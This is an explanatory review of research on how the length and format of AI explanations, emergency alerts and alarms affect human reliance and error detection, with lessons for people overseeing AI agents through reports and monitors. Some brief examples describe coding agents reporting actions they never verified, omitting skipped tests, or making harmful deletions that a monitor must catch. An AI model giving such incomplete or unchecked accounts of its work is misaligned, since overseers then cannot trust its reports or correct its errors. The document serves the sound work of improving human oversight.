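In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people rely on an AI more when it gives an explanation than when it gives none. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers chose questions about obscure facts that fewer than half of people in a pilot answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer was right half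 the time. Each answer came with or without an explanation, in a single paragraph of up to 180 words, and with or without links to three sources.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

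The differences in the first two rows are negative because, on these questions, the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Reliance rose by 11 percentage points for right answers and by less than 5 for wrong ones. With about 308 judgements per percentage, the smaller increase could be chance. Explanations slightly raised the overall share of correct responses, from 44.5% to 47.7%, so these results don't show that removing explanations would make people more accurate.

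Sources did better, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing agreement with wrong ones, although people clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%, close to the level when people saw neither.

Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question if there was no explanation, but only 28% did if there was an explanation. This may matter more to an overseer than the small change in agreement, because a follow-up question can reveal an exception that the explanation left out.

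The experiment compared an explanation with none, so it doesn't show whether 180 words mislead people more than 60.

### A possible best length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a length at which people notice the most errors. They had 24 professionals judge 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a critical thinking test. Each answer gave step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion in 42 to 150 words. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning.

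They divided the answers into three groups by length and estimated the chance that a participant would judge each kind correctly. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| AI's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

People caught fewer than half of the wrong answers when the answers were short or long, which is worse than they would have done by tossing a coin. With short answers, they were about as likely to accept a wrong conclusion (75%) as a right one (72%). With medium answers, they accepted 46% of wrong conclusions and 81% of right ones.

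The intervals for wrong answers overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference. A rough calculation from the published figures gives *p* ≈ 0.02 for medium against short answers and *p* ≈ 0.07 for medium against long. Taken at face value, these values are moderate evidence that people noticed more errors in medium answers than in short ones, and weak evidence that they noticed more in medium answers than in long ones.

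A bigger problem is that there were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length. Each question had an answer of only one length, so a single medium-length answer with an obvious error could have produced the result. If length had no effect and only the questions differed, the medium group would still come first one time in three. GPT-5 may also have written more about harder questions. Friedman and colleagues' analysis allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but it can't fully separate difficulty from length with only one length per question. It also didn't account for differences in participants' skill at the task.

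The planted errors were also unusual because the reasoning was still sound and contradicted the wrong conclusion, so a careful reader could find the error by comparing the two. Several participants noticed this, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". When a model makes a mistake on its own, the reasoning often contains the mistake and supports the wrong conclusion, so more reasoning could make the error more persuasive.

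"Short" and "long" also mean different lengths in different experiments. Friedman and colleagues' median answer was 70 words, which would have been an ordinary long explanation from PaLM 2 in the work by Steyvers and colleagues. Friedman and colleagues' result is a reason to run a larger experiment with the same questions at each length, but it is too weak to support a rule that explanations should be about 70 words long.

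### Extra text that helps people check

A longer explanation can help if the extra text contains something a reader can check. In the experiment with Theta, three of the twelve wrong explanations were self-contradictory. The one about South America included the claim that more than two thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People relied less on wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations than on other wrong answers. A shorter explanation without the two figures would have hidden the error.

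*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), separated evidence from argument more systematically. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's model, were accurate, with help from an AI fact-checker. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident and was right only 60.5% of the time. Different groups of about 70 people saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

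When people saw only search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy was 64%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did not reduce accuracy. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when it was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. The longer display therefore increased overreliance because it included the reasoning and verdicts.

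Another group saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, which neither helped nor hurt. Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored the two arguments. Palod and colleagues found a more encouraging result for paired arguments, but their study was smaller.

The benefit of evidence also depended on skill. In a later round, after many participants had practised, people working without help were right on 83% of all the sentences, up from 75%. Seeing evidence no longer improved participants' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced it.

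### Extra text that wears readers out

A long explanation also takes effort to read. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after the analysis controlled for length. Students who were already confused may have received longer replies, so the length may not have caused the difficulty.

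The effect of length may depend on how densely the text is packed with information. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analysed finance conversations and found that longer replies were associated with more requests for clarification when the text was dense, but not when it was less dense. A word limit could therefore make explanations harder to understand if a model fits the same content into fewer words.

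In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewing a computer-using agent's work missed small but important errors in a wordy list of its steps. With a redesigned display that explicitly stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and became more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Making an explanation easier to read can evidently also raise confidence, so shortening a text doesn't guarantee that readers will judge it more cautiously.

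### An expert with time and a hurried reviewer

These findings are compatible if extra text can impress readers, give them something to check and tire them, and if the balance depends on who is reading. Here is what each effect predicts when an explanation gets longer:

| Effect of the extra text | Expert with time | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cue of competence | Somewhat more confidence, even if the text is padding | More confidence in right and wrong answers |
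| Material for checking | Better discrimination, if the text contains evidence | Little benefit, because she doesn't check it |
| Burden on attention | A small cost in time | More missed errors and exceptions |

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from the first effect, as the padded reviews show. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors followed an AI's wrong suggestions less often than members of the public when they saw only its label for a piece of teaching (66% against 76%). When the AI gave written reasons instead, the groups did not differ significantly. Perhaps plausible reasons persuade experts who would have doubted the label alone.

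How carefully people read an explanation depends partly on motivation, not just time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) suggests that people don't read explanations closely when a task is easy and the AI confirms what they already thought. An expert who has just approved fifty routine reports may therefore read the next one hurriedly, even with plenty of time.

The formula for silence shows how the same explanation can suit one reader and mislead another. In an invented example, an exception applies to one report in five. When it applies, a short explanation mentions it 60% of the time and a long one 95% of the time. The long explanation is clearly better for an expert who reads all of it, because if she finds no exception, she should put the chance that one applies at about 1%, compared with 9% after the short one.

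Suppose a hurried reviewer reads all of the short explanation, but reads far enough into the long one to reach the exception only half the time. When an exception applies, she sees it in the long version 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, of the time. If she sees no exception, there is still about a 12% chance that one applies, so she would have been better off with the short version. She may also feel more confident because the long version looked thorough.

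If the exceptions came in the first two lines of the long explanation, she would see nearly all of them and her risk would also fall to about 1%, with no loss to the expert.

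## Emergency alerts limited to 90 characters

US authorities use Wireless Emergency Alerts to warn people in a particular area about dangers such as floods, and people read them in a hurry. According to Communication Currents, a publication of the National Communication Association, the alerts arrive with a distinctive tone and vibration, and people receive warnings of imminent threats automatically unless they opt out. The government first limited the alerts to 90 characters, then paid researchers to test longer ones, and later raised the limit to 360. People write the alerts, not AI, but the case is useful because researchers gave different people short and long versions and measured what they believed.

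### Why 90 characters, and then 360

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, adopted the 90-character limit in 2008. Every carrier could send a text of that length with little change to its network, and the FCC thought people would read it. Motorola warned that longer alerts would strain the networks, so fewer people would receive them. CellCast, an alerting company, objected that 90 characters were too few for a complete alert. The FCC reasoned that an alert only had to get people's attention, because they could then turn to other media for confirmation and details.

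A New York alert about a wanted terrorism suspect in September 2016 had the words "see media" in place of a picture or link, according to Fortune (2016). Nextgov's *Text-Based Emergency Alerts Could Soon Include More Characters, URLs* (2016) called the alert effective because police caught the suspect hours later, but the timing doesn't show that the alert helped. In Grice's terms, "see media" at least opts out openly, since readers can tell that something is missing.

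That same month, the FCC raised the limit to 360 characters for 4G and newer networks. Its order, *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2016), cites complaints from emergency managers that the old limit forced them to use confusing jargon and abbreviations. One company wanted more than 1,000 characters, but the FCC refused, partly because an industry study had found that anything over 360 would delay delivery and could drain batteries. Officials in Beaufort County also warned that "people will stop reading" after the second screen of text. Carriers had until May 1, 2019 to support the longer alerts, according to an FCC notice (2018).

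### One alert at two lengths

*The Legacy of Dennis S. Mileti and the Future of Public Alert* describes a well-known checklist for writing warnings. A warning should give its source, the hazard, the location, the time and some guidance about what to do. This invented alert fits all five into 87 characters:

> Marlow Fire: Chlorine leak in this area until 6 PM. Stay indoors and close all windows.

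With a limit of 360, the fire department could write this instead, in 356 characters:

> Marlow Fire Department: Chlorine gas is leaking from the Dale Street water plant. Breathing it can kill. If you are between Main Street and the river, go indoors now. Close windows and turn off air conditioning. Go upstairs, not to the basement, because the gas sinks. If you are outside this area, stay away. Stay in until the all-clear, expected by 6 PM.

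| Element | What the short alert drops |
|---|---|
| Source | Nothing important |
| Hazard | Where the gas is coming from, and that it can kill |
| Location | The boundaries of the area |
| Time | That 6 PM is only an estimate, and that people should wait for an all-clear |
| Guidance | Turn off the air conditioning, go upstairs and not to the basement, and stay away if outside the area |

The short alert looks complete, but two of its omissions could lead to deaths. People who associate "stay indoors" with tornadoes might go down to the basement, where the gas collects. Others might go outside at 6 PM while the plant is still leaking.

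### Experiments with longer alerts

Bean, Liu and colleagues reported the main experiments in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (2014). They worked for START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, on a project commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security. In a California laboratory, 155 people each read one of four alerts about an imaginary radiation emergency. One was a standard 90-character alert, "Radiological Hazard Warning in this area until 12:00AM PDT Take shelter now", followed by the initials of the Department of Homeland Security. The other three had limits of 90, 140 and 1,380 characters. They named a state agency as the source, put the guidance before the hazard, and included a map that marked the reader's position.

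The researchers scored each person on three measures. *Understanding* also included one question about whether people believed sheltering would make them safer. *Personal relevance* measured how likely people thought they or others were to be hurt or killed. *Milling* measured how likely people said they were to search for more information before acting. The table shows the share of people whose scores fell in the upper half of the whole sample.

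| Alert | Understanding | Personal relevance | Milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Revised, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| Revised, 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Revised, 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

The longest alert did significantly better than the standard one on all three measures, but the two also differed in the map, the source and the order of the content. The revised 90-character alert is a fairer comparison because it shared those features with the longest alert. Compared with the revised alert, understanding was still 36 percentage points higher with the longest alert, and milling was 23 points lower. The gap in personal relevance shrank to 7 points, which could easily be chance with about 39 people per group.

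In Bean and colleagues' tests, lengthening alerts from 90 to 140 characters didn't help. The FCC's 360-character limit falls between the lengths they tested, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit of longer alerts people get at that limit.

### Whether longer alerts reduce milling

Decades of research on disasters have found that people who receive a warning typically look for confirmation before they act, a behaviour known as milling. Even an emergency manager in one of the project's focus groups said that, after a short alert about radiation, they would probably look for more information before taking shelter. The FCC had counted on milling when it chose the 90-character limit, but milling takes time that people may need to reach safety.

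In a later paper, *Milling and Public Warnings*, the same six researchers (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) report that longer messages made people less inclined to search for and confirm information. They conclude that this shortens the delay before people respond.

The results of the START report's online experiments are more mixed. The experiments tested alerts about radiation, a mall shooting and a tsunami on 767 people, with a separate experiment for each alert length. Their measure of understanding also includes how easily people could decide what to do.

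| Hazard | Measure | 90 characters | 140 characters | 1,380 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Understanding | 28% | 34% | 62% |
| | Personal relevance | 43% | 46% | 57% |
| | Milling | 67% | 68% | 51% |
| Shooting | Understanding | 33% | 54% | 59% |
| | Personal relevance | 33% | 41% | 59% |
| | Milling | 53% | 38% | 52% |
| Tsunami | Understanding | 51% | 51% | 74% |
| | Personal relevance | 52% | 62% | 52% |
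| | Milling | 52% | 46% | 48% |

The longest alert, at 1,380 characters, clearly reduced milling only for radiation. For the shooting, people were least inclined to mill after the 140-character alert. Its 14-point advantage over the longest alert might be chance, because fewer than 90 people read each alert, but there is no sign in the figures that the longest alert worked better.

The wording suggests why 50 extra characters made such a difference for the shooting. The 90-character alert read "Take shelter now Law Enforcement Warning in this area", followed by a time, and didn't mention a shooter. The 140-character alert named the mall, said people had been shot there, and advised readers to leave if they safely could and to hide if the shooter was near. Most people can work out the remaining details of what to do in a shooting, but few know how to shelter from radiation.

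Bean and colleagues also conclude that only long alerts overcome people's preconceptions about a hazard. Understanding differed significantly between hazards with short alerts but not with 1,380-character ones. The table only modestly supports this conclusion, because understanding of the long alerts still ranged from 59% to 74%, compared with 28% to 51% for the shortest.

### Separating length from content

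Another START experiment helps show whether length itself matters. The researchers removed one element at a time from the long radiation alert and gave each of 468 people either the full alert or one of the five shortened versions. The lengths in this table are approximate and were counted from the published texts.

| Version | Length | Knew what to do | Understood the risk | Personal relevance | Milling |
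|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full alert | 1,300 | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| Without the hazard | 1,100 | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Without the guidance | 400 | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |

Understanding depended on more than the length of the alert. People who read the shortest version, at 400 characters, understood the risk about as well as those who read the full alert, but they didn't know what to do about it and were more inclined to search for more information. The version without the hazard was nearly three times as long but much worse at conveying the risk. Removing the source, the location or the expiry time made no significant difference to these measures, although the version without the location still mentioned Los Angeles in its description of the hazard.

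This is good evidence that an alert's effect depends mainly on which facts it contains. It doesn't show how few words are needed to convey those facts, because the researchers removed the guidance entirely and didn't test a shorter version.

Cutting words can also change an alert's meaning. A 140-character alert in the focus groups contained the phrase "Denver PD Shelter now". Because it left out the word "take", some participants thought they should look for a shelter run by the Denver police.

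The times in the radiation alerts were more dangerous. Official alerts give the time when the message expires, and the standard 90-character version wrote this as "until 12:00AM". A reader could easily think the danger ended at midnight. The long version gave the same expiry time but also told people to stay in their shelters until 1 PM, apparently the following day. Bean and colleagues call this way of expressing time confusing and "potentially life-threatening".

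### Reasons to keep alerts short

Some people in the Denver focus groups preferred the 140-character alert, and one predicted that nobody would read a whole paragraph while panicking about a nuclear explosion. Emergency managers also preferred the 140-character alert, although they acknowledged that only the longest alert had enough information to keep people as safe as possible. Bean and colleagues treat this as a conflict between opinion and scientific evidence.

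But the experiments couldn't properly test the managers' worry. Study participants are likely to read all of an alert, whereas someone running down a street may read only two lines. The order of the content matters more for a reader who stops early, and the long alert gave about 900 characters of instructions before it mentioned an explosion. Focus groups found this confusing, and one participant described reading on and wondering what was happening. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend that long alerts state the hazard before the guidance.

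The researchers surveyed 496 people who had received a 90-character alert during a real flood in Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013. More than a quarter had not thought the alert was meant for them, which Bean and colleagues blame on the phrase "in this area". But the share of people checking local media rose from about a third before the first alert to almost half within 15 minutes of it. The FCC had hoped a short alert would have this effect, though the worsening flood and the city's sirens may have contributed to the rise. The interviews also took place at least nine months later, so people may have misremembered the times.

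### Alerts compared with AI explanations

Less milling is an improvement in an emergency, but it may be a bad sign in AI oversight. Opening the full log before approving an agent's work is part of an overseer's job. If a longer explanation makes her feel she doesn't need to look, she may accept more wrong outputs. Similarly, in a study by Kim and colleagues, when a fictional AI called Theta gave wrong answers, people asked far fewer follow-up questions if it had explained itself.

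The alert experiments can't show whether longer explanations increase overreliance. Every alert described an emergency that was real within the story, so believing it was always right. Participants never had to tell a correct alert from a wrong one, and none had become wary after repeated false alarms. They were members of the public who mostly reported what they would do in an imagined emergency. Professional overseers read many reports from the same system and, if they sometimes check the logs, can learn what its short reports tend to leave out.

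The result of removing one element at a time seems more likely to apply to AI-written explanations, because it concerns what readers can learn from a text. An overseer can't infer a missing fact from 1,000 characters about something else. When developers set a word limit, they should decide which facts an explanation must still include.

When an emergency manager writes only a 360-character alert, software at the Federal Emergency Management Agency generates a 90-character version for phones on older networks. According to the FCC, the software fills in a template with fields for the hazard, location, time, guidance and source. A coding agent's report could likewise have a field for skipped tests. If it read "Tests skipped: 0", overseers wouldn't have to guess whether the agent had skipped no tests or just hadn't mentioned them. But a template includes only the kinds of facts its designers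 anticipated. The 90-character template has no field for exceptions, so it would leave out the warning about the basement.

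## Alarms that report one state and alarms that report likelihood

Even a 90-character emergency alert has room for a sentence, but an indicator light can only be on or off. On March 28, 1979, one of these lights misled operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania during an accident that badly damaged the reactor.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Rising pressure in the cooling system opened a relief valve, as it should have, but the valve failed to close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the control room's light for this valve showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The operators believed that the valve had closed and did not heed other signs that it was open.

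The light did not distinguish between sending the valve a command and the valve carrying it out. This is usually harmless because valves usually respond to the signal. But the two differ when a valve sticks, and the light was meant for that case. The President's Commission noted that the plant had installed it after a relief valve stuck open there a year earlier. A coding agent can make the same omission by reporting "Deleted the temporary files" after sending the command without checking the folder.

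A longer label would have fixed only part of this problem. If the label had read "Close signal sent", the operators would have remembered that they didn't know the valve's position, but they would still have needed a sensor on the valve to learn that it was open. Similarly, allowing an agent more words doesn't help it report the result of a check it never ran.

The light was only one cause of the damage. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they thought the system was filling up with water. The Commission found that the reactor core would have escaped damage if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

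The operators also had too many signals. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and nobody could silence the unimportant ones. The printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the operators could have prevented the accident, but did not accept "operator error" as its fundamental cause. The operators had too little information about one valve, but adding more indicators to solve that problem could make the excess of alarms worse.

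### What a yes-or-no alarm hides

Suppose a monitor reads the logs of 10,000 coding-agent jobs and raises an alarm if an agent seems to have deleted something important. Harmful deletions occur in 1% of the jobs. The monitor catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other jobs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful deletion | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No harmful deletion | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
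| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. False alarms outnumber true ones because harmless jobs are 99 times as common as harmful ones. In general, if a hazard is present in a share *p* of cases, and the alarm has a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the chance that an alarm is right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Silence from this monitor is much more informative than an alarm, since only 5 of the 9,410 silent jobs (0.05%) include a harmful deletion.

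Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, work through the same percentages for an airport scanner. They write that the security officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. But the officer doesn't know which 16, so she has to check all 100 or accept missing some threats, unless the alarm gives her a way to tell the bags apart.

The monitor might be able to do that, because some logs will look much worse than others. Suppose it adds one word to each of its 590 alarms, labeling 100 "probable" and the rest "possible", and 60 of the probable ones are right. That leaves 35 true alarms among the 490 possible ones, or 7%. An overseer with time to read 100 logs would find 60 harmful deletions by reading the probable ones, but only about 16 by picking alarms at random.

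### How people respond to false alarms

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk write in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people tend to respond slowly or stop responding when fewer than half of alarms are right. Researchers call this the *cry wolf* effect. People also tend to match their response rate to the share of alarms that are right, so if 60% of alarms are right, they respond to roughly 60% of them.

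Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. In this example, someone who responds to every alarm is wrong 40% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 60% is wrong 48% of the time, because they ignore 40% of the true alarms and act on 60% of the false ones. It would be better to respond to all of them or none, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. For the monitor that is right 16% of the time, an overseer should check every alarm if missing a harmful deletion is more than about five times as bad as a needless check.

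### Experiments with likelihood alarms

A *likelihood alarm* has at least two levels of alert, so it also indicates how probable the hazard is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 with only four people, who did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for signs of a signal. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their attentional load.

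Researchers in Berlin later ran larger experiments with a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. They could click to repair a container, and they lost as many points for a needless repair as for a missed fault. Every version of the system raised 68 alerts, of which 43% were right. The yes-or-no version showed them all in red. A likelihood version showed 16 in red, of which 88% were right, and 52 in yellow, of which 29% were right.

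In the first of these experiments, by Wiczorek and Manzey, people responded to about 70% of the yes-or-no alarms. With likelihood alarms, they responded to 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the yellow ones, and made fewer wrong decisions.

Wiczorek and colleagues then tested 44 students and added a version with three colours, in which 50% of amber alerts and 18% of yellow ones were correct. The table shows the average number of alerts people responded to. The last two columns are estimates from those averages, assuming people chose at random among alerts of the same colour because they had no other information to guide them.

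| Alert colours | Responses | Needless repairs | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 22 | 14 |
| Red, yellow | 16 of 16, 12 of 52 | 11 | 13 |
| Red, amber, yellow | 16 of 16, 12 of 18, 1 of 34 | 9 | 10 |

People made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two colours than with one, and fewer still with three. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the systems, which is disappointing because a missed hazard is usually the worse mistake. The scoring may partly explain this, because it penalised both mistakes equally and so gave participants no reason to investigate a yellow alert that was probably false. An overseer looking for harmful deletions would have a reason to investigate such an alert.

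With three colours, people ignored nearly all the yellow alerts, as if they were green. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that people were treating the system as a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold. They tested this on another 60 students by adding a yes-or-no alarm that sounded only for cases that would have been amber or red. By design, it stayed silent for about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about one for the other systems. Yet people who used it missed the fewest faults, because they trusted it enough to respond to every alarm.

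Halving the number of alerts worked better than grading them by likelihood, which is strong evidence that a more informative alarm is not always better. But the strict alarm was better only because people had ignored so many alerts from the other systems. An overseer who reliably checked every alert would miss fewer faults with the sensitive alarm.

### Which figure to give

Du and colleagues compared three ways of describing an alarm's reliability. Their 60 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred, and could switch to another screen to look for a person in drone photographs. An imperfect detector warned them of danger. One group learned how often the detector was right overall. Another learned its *predictive values*, or how often it was right when it gave a warning and how often it was right when it stayed silent. The third learned what share of threats it detected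 and what share of harmless scenes it correctly stayed silent for.

When the less reliable detector was silent, people who knew the predictive values trusted the silence without checking 84% of the time. Those who knew the overall accuracy did so 47% of the time, and those who knew the detection rates did so 38% of the time. Since silence was correct 92% of the time, the last two groups probably wasted a lot of time checking. The people who knew the detection rates had the lowest total scores, mostly because they neglected the joystick task. All three groups were about equally accurate at finding threats.

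A short explanation can fit either "catches 95% of harmful deletions" or "right 16% of the time" on one line, and both are true of the invented monitor. An overseer who reads only the first may think an alarm is almost certainly right. To avoid that mistake, she would have to know how rare harmful deletions are and do the calculation herself.

Other experiments found no benefit from stating likelihood. In one that Du and colleagues mention, showing people how likely a target was did not make them better at telling sonar targets from noise. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, had people judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and in another experiment it used words, with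 or without a graphic. People did about equally well with every format, but much worse than they could have by combining the aid's judgement with their own efficiently.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an automated system that was sometimes wrong. Showing them the reasoning behind the advice made them more accurate, but showing the system's confidence in each piece of advice did not. This seems to conflict with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that readers were better at judging AI answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. Perhaps this is because most of those readers couldn't check the answers, so a statement of confidence was the most useful information they had. People who can compare the vehicles themselves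 may need it less.

### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

People's responses to frequent alarms have been studied on a much larger scale in prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, unusual doses and possible drug interactions. Doctors can usually override a warning by clicking past it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the override rate for interaction alerts at 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0–86.7%).

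Many of these overrides are good decisions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in many of which pharmacists or doctors judged the overrides afterwards. The share judged appropriate was 63–100% for allergy alerts, but 0–95% for interaction alerts. Each study set its own criteria, and the software and patients differed, so we can't use such a wide range to estimate how often doctors in general are wrong.

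*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Although the practices' software had already filtered out many unimportant warnings, doctors overrode 60% of 24,849 interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If that held for all the overrides, doctors would have wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts. But the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the true figure may well differ.

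Drug interactions rarely harm patients, so false alarms are hard to avoid. According to *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, pharmacists who reviewed patient charts at five Australian hospitals found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed the patient. Software that warned about every potential interaction would have given about 185 warnings where no harm occurred for each one where it did. Some of those 185 could still be useful, since a doctor may prevent harm by monitoring the patient.

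Trials have not shown that drug interaction alerts make patients safer. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01–4.27) but did not significantly reduce the interactions they targeted (0.86, 0.56–1.34). The second interval includes both a useful benefit and some harm. A broader US review, *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, however, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with medication alerts and advice reduces medication errors, and that improved or targeted versions reduce them further.

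### Too little information or too many alerts

Doctors might override an alert because it tells them too little or because they have already seen fifty others that day. Varying the amount of information in each alert separately from the number of alerts would show which matters more.

In a trial in nine intensive care units, software reduced the number of alerts by warning only about drug interactions considered high-risk. Patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from AONL, a US organisation for nurse leaders. As in the Berlin experiment with the strict alarm, people responded better to important alerts when they saw fewer unimportant ones.

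The evidence on content is weaker. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes hospital software that sorted its alerts into three levels. An interception here means that the software blocked a flagged prescription.

| Level | Alerts | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

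The levels indicated how serious each problem was, much as the colours did in Berlin, and doctors almost completely ignored the lowest level. But the levels covered different kinds of error, and a mandatory alert presumably left doctors less choice, so the labels may explain only part of the difference. No published trial appears to have changed the content of drug alerts while keeping their number and consequences the same. The Berlin experiment is a cleaner test of content because everyone received 68 alerts. The extra information there reduced needless actions, but the researchers detected no reduction in missed hazards.

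The two problems can also have the same cause. Poly and colleagues list "patient has already tolerated this combination" among the common reasons for overriding interaction alerts. A longer explanation of the interaction wouldn't help a doctor who knows this. Software that took the patient's history into account could leave out the alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that hospitals commonly try to reduce alert fatigue by using patients' details and laboratory results to decide when to warn.

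### A short signal first, with detail on request

Operators with ten seconds to act can't read a paragraph, so they may need short alarms even if those alarms leave things out. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which vehicle to send on a mission. More detail about the advice improved accuracy overall, but did not cancel out the harm from time pressure. Detail doesn't always slow people down. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, people who saw the system's reasoning made correct decisions faster.

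A layered display shows a short signal first and the detail on request. The best evidence for this design comes from Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical plant experiment, where half the participants could click on a container to see the raw data. Those participants made far fewer wrong decisions than the rest. Among them, people with a yes-or-no alarm checked 92% of alerts, while people with a likelihood alarm checked 92% of the yellow alerts but only 37% of the red ones. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the people with likelihood alarms got more of their other work done. A likelihood label may therefore mainly save time for an overseer who can open the full log.

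These conditions favoured a second layer, because checking took one click and the data settled the matter completely. At Three Mile Island, some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel, where they were available but easy to miss in an emergency. Information in a 4,000-line log behind a link is likewise available but easy to miss.

Optional detail can also help only if people ask for it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let participants choose how much information to see about the advice on each mission. Participants asked for more on 41% of missions and did no better than when the amount was fixed. But always showing more detail did not improve accuracy in these experiments either, so participants may have had little to gain from choosing it. When the researchers combined these results with their earlier work on the same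 task, they found that more detail did improve accuracy.

People may rely on detail instead of checking the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could accept a small penalty to verify the advice with a calculator. Those who saw more detail verified less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. A meta-analysis described in *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that more information generally made people faster and more accurate, but also more dependent on the automation. Designers of layered displays should therefore measure whether overseers still catch the system's mistakes, not just whether they open the second layer.

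In the 2025 experiments, participants asked for detail more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would have worse consequences. An overseer who behaves the same way won't open the log behind "212 tests passed", because nothing in that line suggests difficulty. "212 passed, 3 skipped" is hardly longer and gives her a reason to open the log.
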